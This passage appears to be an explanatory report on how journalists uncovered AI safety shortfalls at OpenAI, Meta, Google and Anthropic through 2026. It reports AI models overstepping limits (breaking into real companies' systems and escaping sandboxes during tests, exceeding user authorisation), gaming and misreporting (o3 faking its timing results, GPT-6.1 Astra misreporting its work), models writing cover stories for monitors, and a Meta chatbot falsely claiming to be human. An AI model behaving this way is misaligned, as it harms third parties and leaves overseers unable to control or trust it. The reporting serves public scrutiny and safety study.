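OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, which are versions given extra training on specialised material. Someone who wanted a model's help with a biological weapon might fine-tune it on scientific papers, so testers should do the same to find out the worst it could do. These tests need special datasets and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a result showing that GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning, but no such result for any newer model.

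This is the best-supported part of the story, because readers could open OpenAI's report and see that the results were missing. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for procedures such as fine-tuning, that it followed best practices, and that it documented its methods openly. It did not claim to have run the tests and left out the results, and it did not address the complaint that it had said it would do more.

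The other claim was that OpenAI had been testing checkpoints, the intermediate versions a developer saves while training a model, and then releasing a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. That may well be true, but outsiders can't compare the two because they have only the released model.

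OpenAI defended the limited testing time by saying that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR, an outside evaluator, tested o3 over three weeks before its release, according to The Decoder. METR considered this a "relatively short time". It had used only simple agent scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and it expected that more effort would have revealed better performance. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quoted these remarks. METR's account is valuable because it comes from a named organisation. It supports the complaint that OpenAI was hurrying its testers, but it also shows that some of them had more than a few days.

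The six-month figure for GPT-4 also needs some care as a baseline. The Financial Times (2023) reported that OpenAI had asked outside experts to "qualitatively probe" the model and try to break it over that period. One of them, Andrew White, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and, with added tools, to find a place that could make it. Six months was the length of the project, not a measure of how many hours each expert spent. A team that works full time for two weeks may do more testing than a busy professor does in half a year.

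### When is a shorter test a worse one?

OpenAI's defence is plausible for one kind of testing, the fixed tasks that a computer can set and mark by itself. These make up a large part of a modern evaluation, and a developer that has automated them can run the same tests faster by adding machines. If there are 1,000 tasks and each takes ten minutes, one machine needs about a week to finish them, but a hundred machines need less than two hours.

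Other kinds of testing can't be divided up like this. To find out what a model can do, testers try something, see where the model fails, and adjust their instructions or tools before trying again, a process called elicitation. If each round takes two days and builds on the last, ten rounds take twenty days, no matter how many machines are available. METR's comment about o3 referred to this kind of work.

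When testers cut elicitation short, they are more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it. If a tester gets a model to plan a cyberattack on the first day, another month of testing would not change that result, but a tester who finds nothing on the first day has learned very little. Even after completing an evaluation, METR can be unable to say where a model's abilities stop. In its preliminary tests of o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, METR found that the model did no better than the best public model it had evaluated, but wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities.

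According to Jikguard, GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that they had found some of the model's concerning capabilities only after two months. Had they stopped after a week, they would have missed those capabilities and reported that the model was safer than it was.

In OpenAI's defense, much of the fall in testing time from months to days could come from experience. Once testers have spent two months discovering a danger, they can write an automatic test for it, and checking the next model for the same danger may take an hour. This defense is weaker for abilities that no earlier model had. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering and to use tools such as web search and programming as it reasoned. Tests based on what GPT-4 could do might not cover the new dangers of such a model.

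Testing early checkpoints of a model could also make the process look shorter than it was. If a developer spends five weeks testing a checkpoint and three days confirming the results on the finished model, a critic can accurately report that the final version had three days of testing. Whether the testing as a whole was enough depends on how much the last stage of training changed the model. A developer could show that the change was small by publishing results for both versions.

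Automation may explain why a test took a day instead of a month, but not why OpenAI published no fine-tuning results for its newer models. The evidence available in April 2025 supported the charge that OpenAI had left out tests it had committed to more strongly than the charge that it had run its tests too fast.

The results mattered because a High rating would have obliged OpenAI to add strong safeguards. According to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found both models below that level in all three risk categories. If the tests had underestimated o3, the company would have released it without safeguards that its own rules required. Nobody has shown that this happened, and METR's three weeks of work on the model provided some protection against it.

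### Testing and release by late 2026

OpenAI's practice in 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to how long it tests its current models, which are far more capable, and the company has since shown that it will sometimes slow down. After a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring. When it said this, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it worked on smaller ones.

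GPT-4o launched on a date that the testers had to meet. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds is a real change from what the Post described, at least in that case. But the company still writes most of the rules for such decisions, and the tests used to assign a model's danger level matter as much as they did for o3.

A pause in training also doesn't guarantee testers time before a release. Held's 2024 promise to the Post was about the length of the process, and the only way to check it is to compare, for each model, the date testers received a version with the date the public did. METR's three weeks with o3 is the kind of figure needed for this comparison.

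More time would not solve every problem with OpenAI's tests. METR's evaluation of o3 had already found that the model tried to cheat in roughly 1% to 2% of test cases. In one case, o3 replaced the functions that measured its running time with code that returned falsely short times, so it appeared extremely fast when it had done little of the work. Nolan reported that the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Testing models like these can itself cause harm, and longer tests give them more opportunities to cause it.

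OpenAI is also losing one of its main ways of checking a model's intentions. Its researchers monitor the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a task, for signs that it is planning something its users did not ask for. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that this method was becoming less effective. If testers can no longer tell from a model's written reasoning what it is going to do, having six months to read it instead of six days will help them much less than it would have with o3.

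## What did Reuters find in Meta's rules for its chatbots?

In August 2025 the news agency Reuters had Meta's own written rules for its chatbots, so its reporter, Jeff Horwitz, could quote what the company allowed. This was firmer evidence than reporters had in the disputes over OpenAI's computing power and testing time, where they relied mostly on what insiders told them.

Meta has put chatbots into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. One of them, Meta AI, is a general assistant. The others are characters with a name, a picture and a personality, and users create most of them from a template Meta supplies. The minimum age for Meta's AI products was 13.

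Meta had told parents the bots were suitable for all ages, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Its guide for parents described the tools as "available to everyone" and mentioned guidelines on what a model "can and cannot produce". The guide did not mention romantic role-play, which Meta's bots offered. A parent would reasonably have assumed that the guidelines stopped a bot from flirting with a child. The rules that Reuters obtained were a safety shortfall when measured against that implied promise.

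### A rulebook for training chatbots

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. It was for the employees and outside contractors who built and trained Meta's generative AI products.

Horwitz told the editor of Tech Policy Press in an interview (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*) that staff and contractors used entries in the document to judge what a model had written. The entry he described contained a sample message from a user, a reply Meta classed as acceptable, and the reason. Meta cautioned in the document that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and Horwitz took the label to mean that the company would not adjust the model to prevent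 them.

A contractor might compare two replies to a 14-year-old, one friendly and one flirtatious. If the rules class both as acceptable, the contractor has no reason to mark the flirtatious one as a fault, and training does not make such replies rarer. Meta had told the people who might have corrected its bots that no correction was needed, though it was not instructing the bots to flirt with children.

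### Where Meta drew its lines

The standards allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to compliment a child's looks. In one approved reply, the bot admired the body of a user who claimed to be eight. The approved examples of role-play with a minor included kissing and other physical intimacy. A bot could not describe sexual acts to a child during role-play, according to the passage quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. The standards also barred it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

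The age limit in that last rule is strange. As Reuters quoted it, the rule applied only to children under 13, who were not supposed to be using the product. It did not cover users aged 13 to 17, who were allowed to use it.

On medical questions, Meta regulated the bots' phrasing more strictly than their accuracy. A bot could not give definitive health advice using words such as "I recommend", but it could tell someone that advanced colon cancer "is typically treated by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals". Meta's stated reason was that it had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The difference in phrasing is unlikely to matter to a frightened patient. Meta did open each chat with a general warning that the information might be wrong.

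The rules also allowed bots to write false stories about real people if the bots said the stories were false. Meta's example was an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection.

Meta banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic, such as race. Its example of an acceptable response was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The exception did not cover dehumanising language.

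The standards for images were just as detailed. Meta AI could show a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not attacking her with it. If a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, it could instead show her holding an enormous fish.

### Meta's reply

Reuters questioned Meta in early August, and the company confirmed that the document was authentic. Before Reuters published its story on 14 August, Meta also removed the passages that let bots flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children.

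Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the company was revising the document and that it should never have allowed such conversations. He called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised content about children and sexual role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

The passages on children are unlikely to have been a drafting slip. They included a general rule, sample replies, an explanation and limits on how far a bot could go, so somebody had thought about what to allow. But the list of approvers does not prove that any of them had read every example, just as Altman's signature on OpenAI's incorporation documents does not prove that he had read them in full.

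Horwitz told Hendrix that, according to Meta, its senior policy staff had never meant to authorise these conversations. If that is true, it still means that Meta had been training its models on rules that contradicted its stated policy, and that its approval process had failed to catch the contradiction.

The Wall Street Journal had reported in April that Meta deliberately loosened its limits. In a 2023 contest at the hacker conference Defcon, Meta's chatbot proved harder to provoke into misbehaving than its rivals, but also more boring. According to the Journal's sources, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that his staff were being too cautious. The company then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, although staff warned that minors would be able to access bots willing to engage in sexual fantasy. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted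 adding safeguards.

This account of Zuckerberg's role depends largely on anonymous employees. If they were right, managers had heard the objection to sexual role-play with minors long before Reuters asked about the rules.

Meta kept the provisions that let bots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults. Stone said the company had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised. Meta did not comment on the examples about race and the royal family.

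Meta also declined to give Reuters the updated document, so outsiders had to take its word for the deletions. Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he understood why Meta had kept the document confidential but found this frustrating, because internal rules are some of the best documentation of how AI systems can be expected to behave.

### A bot that claimed to be real

Horwitz's second story that day, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), showed that the standards did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people or inviting users to meet. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and had recently become confused, had been exchanging messages with "Big sis Billie", a character created by Meta. The bot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. On 25 March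 2025 he hurried out to catch a train there, fell, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

Wongbandue's family gave Reuters the full transcript, which ran to about a thousand words. It began with a warning that an AI had generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but the bot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. Wongbandue told the bot about his stroke and his confusion, and asked several times whether it was real.

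Meta would not comment on the death or explain why its bots could claim to be people. The transcript shows why Wongbandue was travelling but not that the bot caused his fall, and Horwitz acknowledged to Hendrix that bad luck had played a part. Wongbandue's daughter thought he would probably have stayed at home if the bot had not told him it was real.

Horwitz found nothing in the standards that restricted bots from claiming to be human or proposing to meet users, so Big sis Billie had not broken Meta's rules by doing either. When a Reuters reporter tested Meta's characters four months after the death, they were still suggesting meetings and claiming to be real.

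### What the bots did in tests

A written rule is evidence of what a company permitted, but not of how often its bots did it. Meta's document could make the bots look worse than they were if they rarely gave the replies it allowed, or better if they often gave replies it forbade. The Wall Street Journal quoted an internal note in which a Meta employee warned that "within a few prompts, the AI will violate its rules", even with a user who had given their age as 13.

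The Journal's tests supply some of the missing evidence. Horwitz started his chatbot project at the Journal and finished it at Reuters. From January 2025, the Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's bots, posing as users of different ages. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. Many of the characters users had created behaved similarly. The bots often refused or tried to change the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking them to return to the previous scene.

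Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said this use of the product was so manufactured that it was "not just fringe" but "hypothetical". But the company blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI and created a version for teenagers' accounts that refused to go beyond kissing. In tests just before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI still often allowed sexual scenarios with users who merely said they were underage.

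Meta was right that the tests could not measure how common the problem was, because the testers chose what to ask and persisted when a bot refused. If two-thirds of such conversations had turned sexual, that would show how easily a determined teenager could get the same result, but not how many teenagers tried.

But Meta's own product had produced the behaviour, so it was not hypothetical. Even a very low rate could affect many people. In a May 2025 letter to Meta that cited the Journal's story, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) said nearly a billion people used the assistant each month. If one in 100,000 of them had such a conversation each month, that would be about 10,000 people. The real rate could be higher or lower. Meta could estimate it far better than any reporter, but its statement to the Journal, as published, did not include a figure.

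In April, Meta had stopped its assistant from going beyond kissing with accounts it knew belonged to teenagers. The written standards were similar, allowing romance with a child but not descriptions of sexual acts. The April change therefore brought the product closer to the written rules but left the permission for romance in place. Meta deleted that permission in August, only after Reuters asked about the document.

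The Journal was the first to report the results of these tests, and Reuters was the first to disclose the written rules. The two stories are not independent investigations, because Horwitz worked on both, but each provides evidence against Meta's defence to the other. Meta could accuse the Journal of manipulating a bot, but it had written the standards itself. It could also call an example in the standards a mistake, but the Journal's tests had already shown its bots going further than the example allowed.

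### Hosting and producing

Social media companies have long answered complaints about harmful material by saying that their users wrote it. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Horwitz that allowing a user to post troubling content is different from producing it oneself. She said the legal consequences of that difference were unsettled, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

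In some cases, Meta held its bots to a stricter standard than its users. Horwitz told Hendrix he was fairly sure that a user could post a sexualised fan picture of Taylor Swift that Meta AI was not allowed to make. But he had no doubt that Meta would forbid adult users from speaking to children in ways the standards allowed its bots to.

One objection to treating a chatbot's words as the company's own is that users help to shape them by inventing characters and steering conversations. Hendrix mentioned civil society groups that regard a chatbot's output as partly the expression of its creators and users. The objection carries some weight for characters that users made, although the Journal found sexualised ones among those that Meta had approved and recommended as popular. It is much weaker for Big sis Billie, which Meta designed. By Horwitz's account, it was the bot that introduced romance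 into the conversation and proposed a meeting.

Douek's distinction also affects what counts as evidence of a safety shortfall. When a user posts something harmful, a reporter has to show that the platform knew about it or should have removed it. Here, Meta's model produced the words, and Meta's staff had decided in advance which words were acceptable.

### The Pulitzer Prize and the rules in 2026

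Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won the Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting on 4 May 2026. The board had last awarded that prize in 2006, according to Poynter (2026). The Pulitzer citation praised their reporting on Meta's "willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation".

Only two of the six prize-winning stories were about chatbots, and Horwitz wrote both alone. The other four were about fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms, including one on scam advertisements from China that he wrote with Tham. Reuters relied heavily on internal documents for these four too. One included a projection that about 10% of Meta's revenue in 2024 would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, an estimate Stone called "rough and overly-inclusive".

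By 2026 Meta was publicly describing its rules for minors. A24's *Meta anunció nuevas herramientas para acompañar las experiencias de los adolescentes* reports that Meta designed its AI for teenagers' accounts with reference to film ratings for viewers aged 13 and over. Meta AI should not give a teenager an answer that would be out of place in such a film. This standard is much easier for a parent to understand than a confidential 200-page manual, but it does not settle on its own whether a chatbot may flirt with a 14-year-old. Films for that audience often contain romance, and watching two actors kiss is different from having a chatbot flirt with you.

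Meta also lets parents who supervise a teenager's account see which topics the teenager raised with Meta AI over the past seven days, but not the conversations themselves (El Destape, *¿Qué le preguntan los jóvenes a la IA?*). The topics are broad, such as school, entertainment, or health and wellbeing, so a parent who sees "entertainment" could not tell from the list whether the chatbot had been romantic. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October that Meta was bringing similar controls to its separate AI app.

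Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced in July that the company would also alert supervising parents when a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, after a member of staff has reviewed it. Meta will send the alert even if the teenager's intent is unclear. The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised to extend them worldwide by the end of the year.

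These protections work only if Meta knows that a user is a teenager, and a child can avoid them by giving a false date of birth. According to Engadget's *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* (2026), Meta is extending its age-estimation system worldwide. The system moves users who appear to be 13 to 17 into teenagers' accounts, even if they signed up as adults. Depending on how many teenagers it misses, it could fix part of the problem that the Journal found in April 2025, when Meta AI often continued sexual role-play with users who said they were underage.

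## What did reporters reveal in 2026 about models the public could not use?

Wall Street Journal reporters tested how Meta's chatbots treated children by opening accounts and talking to the bots. Nobody outside an AI company can do this with an unreleased model. Companies often don't publish a system card for such a model either, because the White House pledge to do so applies only to public releases.

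Developers can be slow to document even the models they release. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card (its version of a system card) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after telling the magazine that one was "forthcoming". But people could use and test that model, and anyone could see that the card was missing. If a company never releases a model, outsiders have no reason to expect a card and may not know the model exists.

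When the public cannot use a model, a reporter has to rely on people who have seen its test results, or on traces it has left outside the company. Traces are usually better evidence, because if a model has broken into a system, the system's owner can check its own records.

### Gemini's three break-ins

In September 2026 the Journal reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models for several developers, had told Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company. But a real company had the same name, and the test environment had internet access it should not have had. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, the model guessed a password to enter the real company's system. In two other runs, it entered other companies' systems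 with login details it had found online.

Google confirmed the story on 18 September. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that the model had mistaken the websites for part of the test and that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped", according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Since Google had confirmed the break-ins, the dispute was about whether it should have told the public sooner.

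Irregular discovered the problem when it reviewed its tests after the Hugging Face break-in, and it informed Google in late July. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into companies during Irregular's tests, published its own account on 30 July. Google notified the three companies and federal authorities but told the public nothing for about seven weeks, until the Journal asked. By then Google was one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, as Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) pointed out. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) said in its headline that the silence lasted "months", which is a little unfair, since Google did not know about the break-ins until late July.

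Google said it had kept quiet because the model did no damage. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them to the organisation concerned. The comparison is weak because organisations that offer bug bounties invite this search and set its rules. Gemini entered these companies by accident, so they can't have agreed to it.

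The lack of damage is a better argument, but the public has only Google's word for it. Neither Google nor Irregular has named the companies, so reporters cannot ask them. Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing the incidents late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly, according to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*.

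Irregular played down the news, calling it "the same issue that was already reported". That fairly describes the cause, but the Journal was the first to disclose that Google's models, like OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's, had carried out break-ins. Until then, a reader who knew about the other companies' models could reasonably have believed that Google's had not done the same.

Google did not identify the model beyond saying it wasn't the company's latest, so it may have been one the public could use. But an ordinary user could not have discovered the break-ins, because they happened inside a contractor's private test.

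### Tens of thousands of incidents

A week later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of models misbehaving. The figure, which came from unnamed sources, covered any incident in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", in internal testing or in the real world.

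This is a very broad definition. Models had escaped from sandboxes (closed environments for testing), hijacked websites, set up message boards, prompted themselves and tried to avoid monitoring. Some incidents came from deliberate stress tests resembling red-teaming, and most were not known to have caused any real-world harm. The total also included failed attempts, so a model that tried and failed to escape a sandbox would count as one of the headline's "security incidents", a term many readers would take to mean breaches.

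It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Hundreds of agents, which are models working through tasks on their own, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An investigator could record the attack as one incident or as hundreds. Readers also can't use the total to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, because it combines the work of two companies and an unknown number of outside researchers.

The most serious problem is that the total number of incidents comes without the number of runs, or attempts by a model at a task, so readers can't calculate how often models misbehave. Mills acknowledged this. Her sources told her that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour could produce tens of thousands of incidents.

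To see how much this matters, suppose investigators found exactly 20,000 incidents, with at most one per run. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Runs examined | Incidents found | Share of runs with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
| 20,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.1% |

Axios did not give the number of runs behind its total of 20,000 incidents, so readers cannot work out how often the models misbehaved. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten is much less reliable than one that misbehaves in one out of a thousand, but a reporter who knew only the total could not tell them apart. The table also shows that the rate could be small only if the companies examined a great many runs. If they examined 300,000 runs, then 20,000 incidents would be nearly 7% of them, which is not a small rate for this kind of behaviour.

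An incident total also grows when a company tests more or searches its records more carefully. If the press treated that total as a measure of danger, the company that looked hardest for problems would appear the worst.

Mills did report one rate. Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published that week, that the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Multiplying this rate by the number of runs Anthropic carries out would not give a meaningful total, because Anthropic designed these tests so that the model could not complete the task without escaping. The rate shows how the model behaves under that pressure, but not how often it would try to escape during ordinary tasks.

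The 1.5% also came from two evaluations that Anthropic ran without safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Both conditions suggest that the rate in ordinary use is lower. But the figure covers only one model's attempts to escape or tamper with a sandbox, whereas the Axios total includes several other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its boundaries about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1, so some of the models behind the Axios total may have behaved considerably worse.

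For its July disclosure, Anthropic had searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which Claude broke into a real organisation. Applying the 1.5% rate to the same number of runs would give more than 2,100 incidents. The two results are compatible because the 1.5% rate covers attempts to escape under extreme conditions, while Anthropic's count covers actual break-ins. But the gap shows how much the total depends on the definition and the type of test.

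The count of three is more informative than "tens of thousands" because Anthropic published the number of runs and said what it was looking for. But Anthropic did the counting itself, and a search for break-ins at real organisations would leave out most of the behaviour on Axios' list.

Mills inferred that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". The number alone doesn't support this, because 20,000 failed attempts at the same trick would be a simpler problem than five different successful ones. Her reporting does support the narrower claim that the companies had far more incidents to examine than they had described in public. Altman's comments fit with this. He wrote that OpenAI's continuing review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and the company had paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

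Her sources disagreed about how worrying the incidents were. Some people at OpenAI thought the Hugging Face attack was a one-off caused by unusual testing of an unreleased model, and expected later disclosures to be less severe. Other AI executives and safety researchers doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because doing so would mean anticipating every method a model might find.

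### GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September the Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, where it would carry out long tasks with less human supervision. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal on the record that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. But it did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within what a user had authorised, or for telling users clearly what work it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

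These faults are especially serious in a model that works unsupervised. Suppose a user asks one to tidy up a company's customer database, and it deletes some records without permission. The user can restore them from a backup if the model reports the deletions, but if it reports only that the database is tidy, the user may not find out until a customer complains. A model that sometimes exceeds its instructions therefore needs to be more honest about its actions than one that never does, but GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded its instructions and had not reported its actions honestly.

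Jain's account is strong evidence that OpenAI found these problems, because she was a responsible executive describing defects in her own company's product, but much weaker evidence of how bad they were. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, she told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the report did not say which ones. "More deceptive" could mean that the model misreported its work in 2% of tasks instead of 1%, or in 30% instead of 3%. If OpenAI had released the model, the public would have expected a system card with such figures, and users could have tried to reproduce them.

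Outlets wrote that OpenAI had cancelled, scrapped or abandoned the release. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI described the release on 18 November as delayed, saying it needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards. These accounts may differ mostly in wording. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. The October launch did not go ahead, but the public may eventually use a later version of the same model, perhaps under another name.

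The Journal's story, as these outlets relayed it, doesn't show that OpenAI broke a safety promise or made a hollow one. OpenAI had said it would hold its models to a safety standard, this model failed to meet it in the company's own tests, and the company held the model back. The public learned that the standard could stop a launch, which it could not have learned from the launches that went ahead. The public still didn't know how OpenAI would use the model in the meantime, since a company can still run a model on its own computers after deciding not to sell it.

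### What the staff feared

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She had more than two dozen sources, several times as many as the Washington Post had for its story on GPT-4o's tests. The article combines staff opinions, Mills's own conclusions and claims about what the models had done, and each needs a different kind of support.

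The factual claims are that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had made public, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. There is good public evidence for the first claim. Mills pointed out that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. There is less evidence for the claim about control. The Hugging Face attack, in which an unreleased model took part, is one confirmed example, but Mills gave no figures for how often models had escaped control in the tests her sources described.

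Her sources also told her that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers can observe that a model's written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer. They have a harder time establishing that the model wrote the false version to satisfy its monitors, because training can also produce reasoning that merely looks like what people reward. Either way, the people monitoring the model learn less from reading its reasoning, which is consistent with the warning OpenAI's chief scientist had published in September.

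The rest of what the sources said was opinion, and they disagreed. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. As a compromise, some proposed that companies keep future models for internal use. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how severe the risks were. The employees know the models, so their fears are informative, but they are predictions about what executives will do, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier had put safety before profit.

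Several outlets repeated one researcher's remark that the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The researcher was predicting what future models that are smarter than people would do. Mills wrote that the internal models had not yet reached that point.

It is also hard to know how many employees "many" means. OpenAI and Anthropic have thousands of staff between them, and some of the people Mills spoke to about the debate worked elsewhere. Alarmed people are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Two dozen sources are enough to establish that there was a serious argument inside the companies, but not what share of the staff was on each side.

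Axios went further in its headline, which described the models as "too powerful to ever release", although Mills had reported that some insiders considered the problem fixable. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) then described the staff's doubts as secret terror. Mills's main inference, that the difficulty "could significantly slow the AI boom", was more cautious. It is plausible if the companies hold models back, but it depends on how they and their competitors respond.

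In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements at the company, which could slow releases. In its statement of 18 November, OpenAI had also described Control Room, a system that lets it follow the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop them if it detects a threat. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

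Neither company's reply, as Mills quoted it, disputed that the internal models were hard to control. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that the report included no answer from executives to the charge that they would choose profit over safety. Not denying an allegation doesn't confirm it, and both companies had reasons to avoid discussing confidential models. But their statements were about how they were managing the danger, which suggests they did not think their staff had imagined it.

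Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which counts against the middle course. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had never been on sale. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, researchers warned that testing and using advanced models inside a company carries its own risks. If developers keep their best models to themselves and offer only limited access through products for business or science, outsiders will have even less chance to examine what those models can do.

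On the day the story appeared, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Public testimony would let Congress ask how often the models had escaped control and what the tests involved, but it would also require the employees to give their names.

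## Who talks to reporters, and what does it cost them?

Most sources for the stories about OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic stayed anonymous. Current employees know best what a company is doing now, but it can fire them. Former employees no longer face that risk, though their knowledge becomes outdated and many still hold equity. Some of them also ask for anonymity. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an unnamed former senior employee said that OpenAI's reassignment of Aleksander Mądry, who had led its preparedness team, was particularly alarming. The source said that Mądry had for a time been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

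Contractors and outside testers usually see only part of a developer's work, but it can be the important part. Meta wrote its chatbot rulebook for contractors as well as employees, and the Financial Times' eight sources on OpenAI's shortened tests included outside testers. Instead of firing these people, a developer can end their contracts or their access.

### Why they go to the press

Some people go to a reporter after an internal complaint fails. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats repeated this account, which came from the New York Times, in a letter to Altman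 on 29 October. The Democrats added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier congressional letter in August. Nobody has shown that the two employees were the newspaper's sources, but a colleague who knew how the executives had responded would have had little reason to warn them again.

Employees may also have no suitable regulator to call. A mechanic who thinks an airline is skipping inspections can tell an aviation authority, which can ground the aircraft. In 2024 no American agency had similar powers over AI models, and much of what worried employees was legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Those laws did little for someone who feared a danger no law yet prohibited.

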